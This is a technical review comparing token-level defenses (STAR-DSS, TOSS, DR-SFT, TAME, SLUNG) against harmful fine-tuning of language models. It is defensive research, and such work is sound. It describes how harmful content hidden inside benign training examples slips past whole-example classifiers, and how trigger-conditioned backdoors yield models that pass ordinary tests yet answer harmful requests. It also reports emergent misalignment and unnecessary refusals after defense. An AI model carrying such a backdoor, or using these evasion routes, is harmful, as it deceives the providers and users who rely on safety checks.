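STAR-DSS still improved safety on movie reviews with between 0% and 20% harmful data, where Llama-3.1-8B gave an average of 1.52% harmful answers with it and 11.54% without it. But average accuracy fell from 92.39% to 85.48%, a drop that did not appear in the original paper's math tests. Mistral's 60.8% accuracy is not far above guessing on a task with two possible answers.

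In the run with no harmful data, accuracy on movie reviews still fell from 92.4% to 84.8%, although STAR-DSS should behave like ordinary fine-tuning when the classifier considers the text safe. The classifier may not have considered all of it safe, because reviews and news stories often describe violence or crime. If the prompt lowers the score, the model learns less from the harmless label that follows. This would not happen with math problems, and math accuracy did not fall. But the classifier can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen lost only 1.5 points on the same kind of reviews. The penalty may also reduce accuracy more when a model's original way of answering is further from the customer's format.

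Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune STAR-DSS carefully. Their safety test was also easy in one respect, because the harmful training examples and the test requests came from the same collection. Bayesian Data Scheduler, a defense that acts on whole examples, allowed 1.6% harmful answers on BeaverTails but between 8% and 11% on three other sets of requests. Zhang and colleagues did not run STAR-DSS on those three sets.

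### What the theorem guarantees

Peng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how harmful a model can become:

$$\text{Harm}(\theta) \le \text{Harm}(\text{aligned}) + \sqrt{2\,\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}} + \delta(M)$$

Harm is the share of prompts that a model answers harmfully. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence between the two models' complete responses, and $\delta(M)$ is the classifier's worst-case miss rate on harmful segments of length $M$.

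The square root makes this limit very loose. A total KL of only 0.02 over a response gives $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$, so the theorem allows harm to rise by 20 percentage points before counting the classifier's misses. Over 300 tokens, that KL averages less than 0.0001 per token. At a total KL of 0.5, the limit allows a rise of 100 points and so rules out nothing. The proof supports a tighter term, $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}/2}$, which would allow 10 points at a KL of 0.02, but Peng and colleagues kept the looser one for tidiness.

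Adding the miss rate as a third term can only weaken the bound, because an earlier step of the proof already limits harm using the first two terms alone, whatever the classifier does. The third term may even make the bound useless. The classifier always gives the same text the same score, so if it passes even one harmful segment, its worst-case miss rate over all possible harmful segments is 100%.

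The guarantee therefore depends on keeping the KL small, but the loss doesn't do that on segments the classifier scores as safe. At a score of 0.95, the penalty has a weight of 0.025. Suppose training raises the probability of a single token in such a segment from 60% to nearly 100%, which is exactly the kind of change customers pay for. That token alone adds about $\log(1/0.6) = 0.51$ to the KL of any response that contains it, enough to make the limit meaningless for that response.

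A supporting lemma tries to control the KL through the training loss:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{KL}} \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{\lambda\,\min_k(1-s_k)}$$

If the highest score is 0.95 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the KL can be as large as 40 times the loss. To guarantee a KL of at most 0.02, the loss on an entire response, including the ordinary loss on the customer's text, would have to average no more than 0.0005. By comparison, the 270 harmless tokens in the earlier loss-masking example had a loss of 138. The requirement becomes stricter as the highest score rises, and math solutions score close to 1 on average.

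The lemma also equates the KL at positions in the customer's text, which the loss measures, with the KL on responses the tuned model writes itself, which the theorem requires. To cover harmful requests, the theorem requires the KL on the model's answers to those requests, which a customer's file may not include. The difference matters for benign-data erosion, because the penalty almost vanishes when every score is near 1.

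The theorem also doesn't predict how to set the penalty. According to the paper, stronger regularization shrinks the KL term, but raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2 lowered the HEx-PHI score from 85% to 71%. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it can still be true despite this result, but the case for STAR-DSS rests on the experiments.

### Classifiers for unfinished responses

STAR-DSS runs classifiers on partial responses, though they usually judge complete ones. Other researchers have developed classifiers that score a response as a model generates it, in order to interrupt harmful output. A provider could also use these scores to weight training data in the STAR-DSS loss.

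*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one way to get training labels for partial text. For each token, the researchers take the response up to that point, generate several continuations and count how many are unsafe. A second model judges whether the partial response is already unsafe, without predicting what comes next. A token gets an unsafe label only if both tests mark it unsafe. The first test resembles Peng and colleagues' interpretation of their score as an estimate of whether a response will stay safe, but STAR-DSS does not generate continuations.

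In Qwen3Guard's training data, every token after the first unsafe one is labeled unsafe too. *Kelp* (2025) argues for a similar rule: once a response has become unsafe, its score should not return to safe. This makes sense for a system that stops output at the first problem. In training, the rule would change the third segment of the earlier example. If the score stayed at 0.10, the model would learn little from the second piece of advice, but would also get less practice at continuing after harmful text. The rule would also prevent a reassuring sentence in the middle of a harmful answer from restoring full-strength learning.

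How often to update the score is another open choice. *SentGuard* (2026) scores responses at the ends of sentences, because token-by-token scoring often judges incomplete thoughts. *PGuard* (2026) can score a sample of positions instead of all of them, since risk usually appears across phrases or passages and not in isolated tokens. In Peng and colleagues' own test, more frequent scoring generally did better. With harmful responses that ended in a denial, updating the score after every word gave 74% on HEx-PHI and 87% on AdvBench, compared with 65% and 82% when updating every 15 words. On AdvBench, however, updating every ten words did slightly better than every five. Even when scoring happens after every word, each score covers the whole response so far, not just the latest word.

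Late detection would hurt training as well as live monitoring. If a classifier takes 20 tokens to detect that a response has turned harmful, the model trains on those tokens at nearly full weight. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests for such delays by placing background information or disclaimers before the unsafe text. *FreoStream* (2026) identifies false alarms on sensitive but harmless text as another common weakness of these classifiers.

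The benchmark also covers responses that answer several harmless questions before the harmful one, a format similar to a disguise that Peng and colleagues did not try. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier altered responses used fixed templates and left the prompts unchanged. They placed harmful questions and answers inside ordinary examples, and two classifiers blocked far fewer of them. Those classifiers judged whole examples, and the researchers did not test STAR-DSS. A running score could fall when the harmful text begins, or the harmless text before it could keep the score high. An and colleagues look for harmful tokens without a classifier, by comparing the probabilities that two reference models assign to them.

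## Scoring single tokens with pairs of reference models

If a model trained on harmful answers assigns a token a much higher probability than a well-behaved model does, learning that token probably pushes the customer's model in the harmful direction. Wang, Shi and colleagues used a comparison like this between two reference models to choose PACT's list of refusal words, but they fixed that list before the customer's data arrived. Two newer methods, TOSS and DR-SFT, score every token of the customer's responses in context, so the same word can count fully in one sentence and hardly at all in another.

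### Damage after the fifth token

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, presented TOSS at the ICLR 2026 conference. They began by asking where in a response ordinary fine-tuning does its damage. At each token, they measured how far the customer's fine-tuned model had moved from the safe original, and subtracted its distance from a deliberately harmful version:

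$$\Delta_t = D_{\text{KL}}(\text{customer's model, safe model}) - D_{\text{KL}}(\text{customer's model, harmful model})$$

A higher value means the customer's model has moved away from the safe model and toward the harmful one. The largest shifts came in the first few tokens, as Qi, Panda and colleagues had found. But some later tokens, including the seventh, also shifted a lot. Some of these, such as "crime", were openly about harm, while others looked harmless.

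The researchers then masked the first five tokens of every response. The model's answers to HEx-PHI prompts became safer than after ordinary fine-tuning, but its answers to general instructions got worse. In one multiple-choice example from the training data, the response begins with the letter of the correct option, so the mask removes the answer.

### How TOSS scores a token

TOSS starts by training two copies of the provider's aligned model, one on harmful answers and the other on good examples of the customer's kind of task. In the main experiments, the harmful data were about a tenth of a public red-teaming collection from Anthropic, in which people tried to get harmful answers out of a model. The task data were about 3% of OpenOrca. Both copies were trained with LoRA, which kept the compute low.

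Both copies then read the customer's file. For each response token, TOSS computes

$$S_{ij} = \log p_{\text{harmful}}(y_{ij} \mid x_i, y_{i,<j}) - \log p_{\text{task}}(y_{ij} \mid x_i, y_{i,<j})$$

A positive score means that the harmful model finds the token more likely. Two made-up tokens show the range:

| Token | Probability, harmful model | Probability, task model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
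| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | +1.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.69 |

Only the ratio matters. A rare word with probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002 would also score +1.10, although neither model expects it.

Comparing each copy with the aligned model they both came from splits the score into two parts. If the aligned model gives token A a probability of 0.3, training on harmful data has doubled that probability, which adds $\log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69$ to the score. Training on the task has lowered it by a third, which adds $\log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41$. A token therefore scores high if harmful training makes it more likely, task training makes it less likely, or both.

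TOSS ranks all response tokens in the file together and masks the 10% with the highest scores by setting their factor $w_{ij}$ in the loss formula to 0. Every other token's factor is 1. Whether token A is masked depends on the rest of the file, because a score of 1.10 might be among the highest in a mostly clean file but fall below the cutoff in a very harmful one.

TOSS ranks tokens across the whole file, so it can mask much of one response and none of another. When Li and colleagues instead masked the same share of every response, safety was much worse. This uniform masking left too many harmful tokens in harmful responses and removed useful text from harmless ones.

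Both reference models contribute. Scoring with the harmful model alone improved safety but clearly hurt performance on general instructions, probably because a token can be common in both harmful and useful answers. Scoring with the task model alone improved performance on general instructions but not safety.

A weakness of TOSS is that it masks a fixed share of tokens, a tenth, whether a file contains only recipes or is entirely harmful. A provider could choose a different share for each file, but would need to estimate how much harmful content it contains.

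### Retraining the harmful model

The quality of the scores depends on the model that represents harm. When Li and colleagues trained that model on 1,300 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to HEx-PHI beat those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model 69% of the time. The win rate fell to 56% with 1,000 examples and to 44% with 500, which is worse than using no defense.

A variant called TOSS-Pro improves the harmful model with examples from the customer's own file. It scores the file, then collects the examples that contain the highest-scoring tokens, up to a set number. It adds these to the harmful training data, trains the harmful model further and scores the file again. The task model stays the same because updating it in a similar way brought no benefit.

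After two rounds, all three versions of the Llama-2 test reached a win rate of about 74%, including the one that started with only 500 harmful examples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the HEx-PHI win rate rose from 87.5% to 91.1% after one round and 93.8% after two. Adding random examples instead gave 87.4%, so the improvement depended on which examples were added.

About a fifth of the examples in these files were harmful, so TOSS-Pro had plenty to find. In a clean file, the highest-scoring examples would be harmless, but TOSS-Pro would still add them to the harmful training data. The paper tests only the basic version on benign data, so it doesn't show how much this matters.

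### What the win rates leave out

The main test used the same mixture that Shen and colleagues had used for SEAL, which learns which whole examples to keep: 90,000 ordinary instructions and 22,000 harmful examples. GPT-4o compared each defended model's answers with those of a model trained on the whole file. The safety prompts came from HEx-PHI and from Anthropic HH, a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harm. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

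| Method | Win rate, Anthropic HH | Win rate, HEx-PHI | Win rate, general instructions | Attack success, HEx-PHI | Harmfulness grade (1–5), HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50 | 50 | 50 | 86.96% | 4.18 |
| Random 10% of tokens masked | 52.50 | 65.03 | 47.97 | 82.72% | 3.52 |
| SEAL | 58.20 | 68.83 | 57.41 | 73.93% | 3.02 |
| TOSS | 88.82 | 87.54 | 68.37 | 54.54% | 2.72 |
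| TOSS-Pro | 88.85 | 93.79 | 68.85 | 43.63% | 2.09 |

A win rate measures how often the judge preferred one model's answers to another's, not how often either model's answers were safe. If both models give harmful instructions, the less harmful answers still win, and the comparison model here had lost most of its refusals. Masking random tokens won 65% of the HEx-PHI comparisons but lowered the attack success rate only from 87% to 83%. TOSS won 88%, but its attack success rate was still 55%.

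The attack success rates probably understate the defended models' safety, because they count every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. For example, when asked how to lace food with addictive drugs, the TOSS model replied "Oh no, little one!" and recommended healthy food, a refusal that a phrase list would probably miss. The harmfulness grades, which come from an AI judge, avoid this problem and rank the methods in the same order. None of these measures includes the model before fine-tuning, so they show that TOSS reduced the damage but not how much of the original safety remained.

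As with SEAL, the test favored the method. The two reference models were trained on the same kinds of data as the customer's file, so the method could score a token correctly from style alone.

To vary the benign data, Li and colleagues used 45,000 math problems with 11,000 harmful examples. TOSS won 93% of the HEx-PHI comparisons, against 53% for SEAL, and reached 63.0% on GSM8K, compared with 58.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. When they set the harmful share of the general file to 30%, 50% and 70%, TOSS won 69% to 70% of the HEx-PHI comparisons each time. This steady win rate is weak evidence that the model stayed safe, because a mask on 10% of the tokens could cover at most a seventh of the harmful ones in the 70% file if harmful and harmless responses were about equally long.

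An independent test supports most of TOSS's advantage over SEAL. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defenses with its own on the same mixture. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TOSS won 78.8% of comparisons on Anthropic HH and 85.4% on HEx-PHI, while SEAL won 62.5% and 65.6%. TOSS's lead on HEx-PHI was about 20 points, as in the original paper, but its lead on Anthropic HH was 16 points rather than 31.

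The two papers disagree more about false refusals. Li and colleagues found refusal phrases in under 1% of the TOSS model's answers to general instructions, slightly fewer than after ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues used an AI judge and found unnecessary refusals of harmless requests in 10.4% of cases, against 4.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the gap may come from differences in the requests, but a judge can also recognize refusals with unusual wording. If the phrase list missed safe replies like the one about food, it could have missed unnecessary refusals too.

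### Masks for other models and harmless data

A provider that offers many models would want to score a customer's file once and reuse the result. TOSS masks apply to individual tokens, so reuse is simplest between models with the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Li and colleagues scored the file with Llama-3-8B and used the masks to train two smaller Llama models. On HEx-PHI, the 1-billion-parameter model beat ordinary fine-tuning in 70% of comparisons and the 3-billion-parameter model in 67%. Reusing SEAL's selection gave 60% and 51%, respectively. A much simpler whole-example filter, which compares short word sequences, reached 66% for the smaller model but only 53% for the larger.

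Reuse can fail when the tokenizers differ. If one model treats "malware" as a single token and another splits it into "mal" and "ware", a mask for the first has no exact match in the second. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, tested this on Dolly after removing safety-related examples. They compared masks made for another model with masks made using reference models built from the target model itself. Their own method, DataShield, marks stretches of raw text, which any tokenizer can use. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI:

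| Target model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random masks | TOSS, reused masks | TOSS, own reference models | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 64.5% | 61.2% | 42.1% | 19.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% | 38.8% | 40.2% | 20.1% | 6.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 55.1% | 47.3% | 45.8% | 22.1% | 13.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.2% | 29.7% | 36.2% | 19.6% | 6.4% |

The reused masks helped Phi-3-medium, but for the other three models they were at best slightly better than random masks. For two models they were worse than no defense. The same happened with Alpaca, where reused masks raised Qwen3-4B's attack success rate from 32% to 38% and Gemma-3-12B's from 24% to 34%. Besides the different tokenizers, another cause may be that reference models built from one model misjudge which tokens would damage another.

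In Wu and colleagues' test, TOSS with its own reference models cut every model's rate substantially, even though Dolly contains almost nothing that a classifier would flag. The result is more convincing because Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had little reason to flatter TOSS. It makes token scoring one of the few fine-grained defenses with evidence against benign-data erosion. Li and colleagues' own test on harmless data, which combined 90,000 ordinary instructions with smaller sets of benign examples already known to weaken refusals, had less impressive results. TOSS won 55.8% of the HEx-PHI comparisons, against 55.6% for SEAL, and 57.6% of the Anthropic HH comparisons, against 51.8% for SEAL.

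Building new reference models for each target adds computing time. Chen and colleagues found that the full TOSS procedure took 1.72 times as much computing time as ordinary fine-tuning, while SEAL took 2.05 times as much. Wu and colleagues needed more than 11 hours to prepare about 14,000 Dolly examples for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with TOSS, and about two hours with DataShield. A provider could reuse the harmful model for many customers, but could reuse a task model only for customers with similar tasks.

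### Comparing an aligned model with a misaligned one

DR-SFT, which An and colleagues published in June 2026, compares the original aligned model with a misaligned copy and needs no task model. The researchers made the copy by training the aligned model for one pass on 2,500 harmful answers from a public safety dataset. DR-SFT lowers a token's weight gradually instead of masking a fixed share of the tokens in the file.

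Let $p_a$ be the probability that the aligned model gives a token and $p_m$ the probability from the misaligned one. DR-SFT combines them into a control value:

$$\eta = 1 - 4\min\!\left(\frac{p_a}{p_a+p_m},\; \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the aligned model assigns the token at least as high a probability as the misaligned model does, $\eta$ is −1. As the misaligned model's probability becomes much larger than the aligned model's, $\eta$ approaches 1.

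The loss borrows its form from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A customer's file has no such pairs, so DR-SFT uses the two reference models in their place:

$$\ell_t = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_a} - \eta\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_m}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability from the model in training. Differentiating gives the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by two factors:

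$$\nabla\ell_t = -\,\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\eta\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_m} - \log\frac{p_\theta}{p_a}\right]\right)(1-\eta)\,\nabla\log p_\theta$$

An and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001. At that value the sigmoid stays very close to 0.5 for any ordinary probabilities, so the token's weight is almost exactly $(1-\eta)/2$:

$$w_t \approx \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{2p_a}{p_a+p_m}\right)$$

Despite its complicated loss, DR-SFT is therefore nearly the same as ordinary fine-tuning with a fixed weight for each token, and the provider can calculate these weights before training. This reading fits the researchers' tests, in which making $\beta$ a hundred times larger changed the attack success rate by less than one point.

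Three invented tokens show how the weights behave:

| Token | Aligned model | Misaligned model | $\eta$ | $1-\eta$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a harmful answer | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Harmless token | 0.50 | 0.45 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Later in a harmful answer | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 1.60 | 0.80 |

The model learns the harmless token normally and learns very little from the start of the harmful answer. The last row shows a weakness that PACT also has. After harmful text, even an aligned model may predict the next harmful word fairly well, so the gap between the models shrinks and the weight rises. The researchers' measurements show this pattern, with the strongest suppression on the early tokens of harmful responses. DR-SFT doesn't require locating the start of harmful text in advance, but it still works mainly near that point.

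The paper also proves limits on the gradient. For example, if the aligned model assigns a token less than 4% of the probability that the misaligned model does, the token's weight is at most about 0.08. This follows almost directly from the definition of $\eta$. The theorem doesn't show that harmful tokens will have such a large gap, because the size of the gap depends on the two reference models.

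DR-SFT did well when harmful examples were separate from other data. After DR-SFT on the 100 PureBad examples, the three models tested gave harmful answers to 2–4% of HEx-PHI requests, compared with 88–95% after ordinary fine-tuning. With harmful data from BeaverTails, DR-SFT reduced the rate from about 64% to 9–17%.

Constrained fine-tuning, also known as Deep Token, did worse than DR-SFT in these tests, partly because of the training setup. For Llama-2, An and colleagues left out the initial gradual increase in learning rate that Qi, Panda and colleagues had used with constrained fine-tuning. Adding it lowered the constrained model's attack success rate from 25.2% to 6.1%, while DR-SFT's stayed at 2.1%. This reduced DR-SFT's advantage from 23 percentage points to four.

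The same caution applies to the results on harmless data. After training on SAMSum summaries, Llama-2's attack success rate was 22.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.1% with DR-SFT. Qi, Panda and colleagues had reached 3.8% on this dataset with a gradual start alone. DR-SFT lowered the rate less for Gemma-3-4B (from 24.8% to 13.6%) and Qwen2.5-7B (from 20.5% to 14.2%), and summary quality fell by about three points for both.

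Preparation takes little compute at this scale. Training the misaligned copy of Qwen2.5-7B took 62 seconds on four high-end processors, and scoring about 8,000 math examples took another 52 seconds. The provider needs to train the misaligned copy only once for each model it offers.

### Examples that contain both benign and harmful content

Token scoring should help most when a single example contains both useful and harmful text. An and colleagues built datasets of such examples by combining math problems or dialogue summaries with harmful content from PureBad or BeaverTails. The attack success rates and task scores were:

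| Model | Content | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, constrained | Attack success, DR-SFT | Task score, ordinary | Task score, DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Math and PureBad | 42.2% | 20.3% | 1.3% | 40.6 | 38.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Math and BeaverTails | 37.7% | 22.1% | 2.9% | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Summaries and PureBad | 77.2% | 74.7% | 48.7% | 51.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math and PureBad | 81.2% | 51.8% | 33.3% | 76.1 | 74.4 |
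| Qwen2.5-7B | Math and BeaverTails | 54.5% | 48.7% | 26.5% | 74.7 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Summaries and PureBad | 83.3% | 74.1% | 40.9% | 51.1 | 50.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Math and PureBad | 91.5% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 63.4 | 64.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Math and BeaverTails | 59.7% | 50.7% | 19.0% | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Summaries and PureBad | 90.0% | 82.7% | 75.4% | 50.5 | 47.9 |

DR-SFT had the lowest attack success rate in every row, though it usually lowered the task score by one to four points. The paper claims that DR-SFT reduces the attack success rate to between 1% and 3% "across several configurations", but only two rows, both for Llama-2, fit that claim. In the other seven, the models still answered between 19% and 75% of harmful requests.

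The defense was much less reliable on mixed content. Qwen2.5 had an attack success rate of 1.8% after DR-SFT training on PureBad alone, but 33.3% when the same kind of harmful content was combined with math. This may be because an aligned model is less likely to refuse partway through a response that has so far been helpful. That would raise $p_a$ for the harmful text and narrow the gap that DR-SFT relies on.

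The rate also depended heavily on the benign part. Llama-2's rate was 1.3% with math as the benign text and 48.7% with dialogue summaries, although PureBad supplied the harmful part both times. The paper does not explain the difference. A provider that got a good result on one customer's task could not assume the defense would work on another's.

These files consisted entirely of mixed examples, which is an extreme case. In a smaller test, An and colleagues replaced only some of the math examples with mixed ones and trained Qwen2.5. With 5% mixed examples, the attack success rate was 51.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.6% with DR-SFT. Even with 1%, DR-SFT prevented only about half of the harmful answers, lowering the rate from 31.8% to 16.3%.

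The researchers also trained models to misbehave only when a trigger was present. They did this by adding examples of refusals to the mixed data. Without the trigger, every model gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of requests, even after ordinary fine-tuning. With the trigger, the rates were:

| Model | Content | Ordinary | Constrained | DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Math and PureBad | 85.5% | 67.6% | 26.3% |
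| Llama-2-7B | Math and BeaverTails | 74.8% | 68.4% | 49.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Math and PureBad | 91.2% | 80.8% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Math and BeaverTails | 71.3% | 64.2% | 38.5% |

DR-SFT was again clearly the best of the defenses tested, but models trained with it would pass an ordinary test and still answer between a fifth and a half of the harmful requests that included the trigger.

### Harm that the reference model never saw

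Token scoring can detect harm only if the misaligned model has learned to predict it, a limitation An and colleagues acknowledge. If a customer's file contains a type of harm that was missing from that model's training, the two models may give its tokens similar probabilities. In the extreme case, the two models' probabilities match on every token, $\eta$ is always −1, and DR-SFT becomes a form of constrained fine-tuning. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the constraint has almost no effect, so the provider would in effect be running ordinary fine-tuning.

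The DR-SFT experiments barely test this limit. The misaligned model's training data covered 19 categories of harm, including violence, drugs, fraud and privacy violations, and these overlap heavily with the categories in PureBad and BeaverTails. Llama-2's attack success rate on BeaverTails stayed at about 14% to 15% when the researchers cut the misaligned model's training set from 2,500 examples to 500, and rose to 19.8% with 250. DR-SFT seems to need fewer harmful examples than basic TOSS, but reducing the number of examples doesn't test what happens when a whole category is missing.

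Li and colleagues came closer to testing coverage. They removed privacy violations from the harmful model's training data, then added harmful privacy examples from another dataset to the customer's file. TOSS lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attack success rate on HEx-PHI from 88% to 53%, nearly the same as in the main test. But privacy is only one of HEx-PHI's 11 categories, and they didn't report a separate result for it, so the model could have answered every privacy request with little effect on the average.

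Privacy violations may also be easy to detect without training on them, because answers about stealing personal data share much of their wording with answers about other crimes. Subtly wrong medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment, shares much less of that wording. A model trained on openly criminal instructions might not be especially likely to recommend the wrong dose of a drug, and then neither method would give the harmful number a high score.

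## What loss masking removes and what it leaves behind

TOSS excludes the tokens with the highest harm scores from the loss, but they remain in the model's input. Harmful tokens would therefore still have some influence on training even if the mask covered all of them. How much influence they have depends on what follows them in the text and on what the model had already learned.

### What a masked token still teaches

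If $h_j$ is the internal state that the model computes on reading a masked token $y_j$, the gradient that reaches this state is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = -\sum_{t>j} w_t\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\partial h_j}$$

The masked token's own factor, $w_j$, does not appear in the sum because the model predicts $y_j$ before reading it, so setting $w_j$ to 0 leaves the sum unchanged. Training still adjusts how the model represents the masked token so that the model gets better at predicting the unmasked text that follows.

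Suppose a response explains how to pick a lock, then recommends storing the tools in a dry case, and the provider masks only the explanation. Fine-tuning doesn't train the model to write the explanation, but it does train the model to continue helpfully after one. If the harmful passage comes at the end of the response, the later factors are also 0, and almost nothing remains in the sum.

Training on the unmasked tokens can still make a masked token more or less likely, because all positions share the same weights. The KL penalty in STAR-DSS, by contrast, holds a token's probability near its original value.

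### Masking bad medical advice

Training a model on wrong medical advice can cause emergent misalignment, though the advice may contain no openly harmful words. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) looked for the tokens in such advice that cause the misalignment. They started from a public version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that earlier researchers had misaligned by training a LoRA adapter on 7,049 medical questions with fluent but incorrect answers.

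The adapter is separate from the original weights, so Masud and Parvez could compare the model with and without it. A token's score is the change that the adapter makes to its log-probability:

$$s_i = \log p_{\theta_0+\Delta\theta}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

$\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the adapter. A token that rises from a probability of 0.1 to 0.4 scores 1.39, while one that rises from 0.8 to 0.9 scores 0.12.

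The change was concentrated in a few tokens, with the top 5% accounting for 32% of the total positive score. Medical terms were rare among them. Common high-scoring tokens included "completely", "perfectly", "safe", "minimal" and "unnecessary". Masud and Parvez suggest that the misalignment may come less from the answers' flawed content than from their unwarranted certainty.

The evidence for this is mixed. Unpredictable words tend to score higher whatever they mean. After accounting for unpredictability, words of certainty were about 1.9 times as common as expected among Llama's highest-scoring tokens, but only 1.1 times as common among Qwen's. The highest-scoring tokens also include pieces of negations such as "isn't". In "a check-up isn't necessary", that piece affects more than the tone, because it makes the advice wrong.

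To test whether the scores matter, Masud and Parvez masked the top 40% of response tokens and trained new, smaller models on the same text. Each model answered eight non-medical questions 100 times. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the table gives the share that were coherent but clearly misaligned:

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
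| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The random mask shows that training on fewer tokens doesn't by itself prevent the misalignment. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the top mask removed much more of the training signal than the random one. High-scoring tokens tend to be ones to which the original model assigned low probability, and these have the highest loss. Masking the 40% of tokens with the lowest probability under the original model might have worked nearly as well. Masud and Parvez leave a better-matched control for future work.

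The mask also made the Llama model worse at predicting bad advice held back from training. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 6.3 to 12.5. The increase was mostly on the targeted words. Perplexity on words of certainty was 29.4 with the top mask and 8.0 with the random mask, compared with 5.4 and 4.2 on medical vocabulary. But every answer in the file was flawed, so a provider wouldn't want the model to learn all of it well. The experiment can't show how much the mask would impair learning for a customer whose data is mostly good.

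Masud and Parvez call their study preliminary. It covers one kind of bad advice, with one training run per condition and student models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They deliberately used a strong mask and did not try smaller ones.

For a provider, the bigger obstacle is that TAME needs a harmful update in advance. The provider could create one by training once on the customer's file, but the scores would mark whatever that training taught most strongly, harmful or not. On a file of good support tickets, the mask would remove the style the customer was paying for. TOSS reduces this problem by subtracting the score of a model trained on the customer's kind of task. TAME is better suited to finding which tokens caused a known failure than to screening new files.

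### Reading risky text without learning to write it

SLUNG, the method in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025), deliberately uses what a model still learns from masked tokens. It is meant to produce models that recognize toxic text but don't write it. It leaves the risky tokens in the training text and either masks their loss or replaces it with a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The penalty is 2.3 for a token with a probability of 0.9 but only 0.05 for one with a probability of 0.05. It would therefore have little effect on harmful tokens that are already unlikely under an aligned model.

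The SLUNG study continued pretraining the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo 1B on about 4 billion tokens, 5% of them from toxic Reddit posts. Models trained with either version of SLUNG produced text that was much less toxic than that of a model trained ordinarily on the same data. Yet their internal states distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones better than the ordinary model's did. Training only on the harmless sentences from Reddit did not bring this improvement, so the SLUNG models must have learned to recognize toxicity by reading tokens they were not trained to write.

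Unlike the mask, the penalty made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity of 17.9 compared with 17.1 for the masked version. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues also had to limit the penalty to the most clearly toxic sentences, because penalizing borderline ones degraded the model. A classifier's false alarms therefore harm the model more with a penalty than with a mask.

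Another experiment shows more precisely what a mask leaves behind. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 1B on sentences about invented authors and masked or penalized only the authors' names. Then they asked the models questions about those authors:

| Training | Answers that included an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
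| Names penalized | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often copied a name from the question. After training with masked names, the model rarely wrote one, but it had still connected the facts to the names it had read. Likewise, if a provider masked only the name of a poison in a harmful answer, the model could still learn about the poison from the rest of the sentence.

The names became rare even though masking did not penalize them. Training on the other tokens was enough, probably because it taught the model to continue without a name. The change was useful here, but masking does not ensure that a masked token's probability will move in the desired direction.

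### Replacing tokens outright

Comparing loss masking with hiding the tokens altogether shows most clearly how much a model learns from tokens it sees but isn't trained to predict. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made this comparison while pretraining models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They withheld medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, using a classifier to label the medical tokens. For some models they only masked the loss on those tokens, and for others they also replaced each token with a placeholder so that the model never saw it.

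They then measured how easily someone could restore the missing ability. They fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as a model pretrained on everything. Their comparison included models pretrained without whole medical documents, and a model treated with RMU, an "unlearning" method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a topic. For the largest models, the amounts of fine-tuning data needed were:

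| Method | Tokens needed, compared with document filtering |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after pretraining | About 0.7 times |
| Whole documents removed | 1 |
| Medical tokens masked | 2 times |
| Medical tokens replaced | Nearly 9 times |

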